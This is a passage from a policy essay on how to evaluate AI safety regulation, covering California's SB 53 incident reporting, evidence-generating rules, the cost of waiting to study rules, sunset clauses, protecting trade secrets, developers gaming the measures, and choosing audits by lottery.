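California will collect some of the data needed. Its incident reports are due every January, and the California Office of Emergency Services listing gives no end date, so they could continue for many years. Under SB 53, members of the public can report incidents as well as developers, much as the California report recommended. Officials could also compare the incidents that employees disclosed with those that developers reported to estimate how many both had missed, as researchers do with workplace injuries. The lists would probably be too short for a precise estimate, but finding even one serious incident that a developer left out would be informative.

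The law doesn't require developers to report agent hours or any other measure of use, or how hard they looked for incidents. Its yearly review mainly concerns whom the law should cover, not whether it works. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Without better data, that evaluation could easily resemble HSE's.

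Bommasani and colleagues also warn that regulators need staff to read and investigate reports. They cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of US cyber incidents will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. Even compulsory reporting can be poor, as it is for bad reactions to vaccines.

One proposal to encourage testing before release would make evaluation harder. Under it, a developer that tests enough and publishes a summary could be exempt from compulsory incident reporting. The incident record would then lack data from the developers that test most, so nobody could find out whether their testing had worked.

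### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence?

People with opposing views on AI regulation often agree that it should be evidence-based, but they mean different things by this. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, saying that regulation should draw on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. An early rule may turn out to be useless, and rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone.

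Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In their view, the first AI rules should help people find and study the risks.

The California report takes a similar position. It quotes an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma" that acting early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared. In response, Bommasani and colleagues propose rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. They add that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This comparison is less helpful than it sounds, because physicists understand nuclear explosions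 very well, while experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how it would happen.

Waiting to study a rule before adopting it can be expensive. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and has an even chance of preventing either $4 billion of harm a year or none. Adopting it gains $1 billion a year on average, so waiting two years for a study gives up $2 billion. If the study settles whether the rule works, the government avoids wasting $1 billion a year in half of all cases, which saves $0.5 billion a year on average. Those savings take four years to make up for the delay. A government that studies the rule while it is in force gets the same information without the delay.

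This argument assumes that the rule can be studied while it is in force and that legislators would repeal it if it failed. A clause like Scotland's, under which the law lapses unless legislators renew it, makes repeal easier. But a study of catastrophes will almost always be inconclusive, so the law will lapse even if it works if renewal requires proof of fewer catastrophes, and will probably continue for ever if ending it requires proof that it is useless. It would be fairer to base renewal on questions a study can settle in a few years, such as whether developers run the tests they promise.

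Rules that only generate evidence can also become a substitute for protection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more without changing what they do. They recommend that governments decide in advance how to analyse the information and act on it.

### Secrecy, gaming and fairness

Developers can reasonably object that incident records and audits would expose trade secrets or security flaws. Under the California report's approach, they can publish what their competitors already know, give sensitive business information to a government that can protect it, and warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing the details. Evaluators would still get most of what they need, because agent hours and drill results don't explain how to attack a model. Some findings about biological or cyber risks should stay with a few cleared experts,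 and the public would have to trust those experts' conclusions.

Gaming is harder to prevent, since a developer that knows the measures can aim for them. It could count idle agents to inflate its agent hours or train a model on a published test. Regulators can publish the method but keep the test questions secret, change them every year, and choose which promises to check only after the developer has submitted its records. They can also keep the evaluation separate from enforcement, so that a developer doesn't pay a fine for reporting more incidents. That separation has limits, because officials can't ignore a serious danger they learn about through the evaluation.

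A lottery would leave some developers unaudited when a mistake could kill people, but if the regulator can afford only two audits a year, any method would leave out four of the six. Drawing lots does no harm if the regulator has no idea which developers are most dangerous. If it has good reason to worry about one, it should audit that one and draw lots among the other five for the second audit. The first year's comparison is then weaker, because only one of the audited developers was chosen by lot, with a 1 in 5 chance. The regulator should also audit any developer straight after a serious incident, whatever date it drew. Researchers can allow for this by analysing each developer according to its original date.
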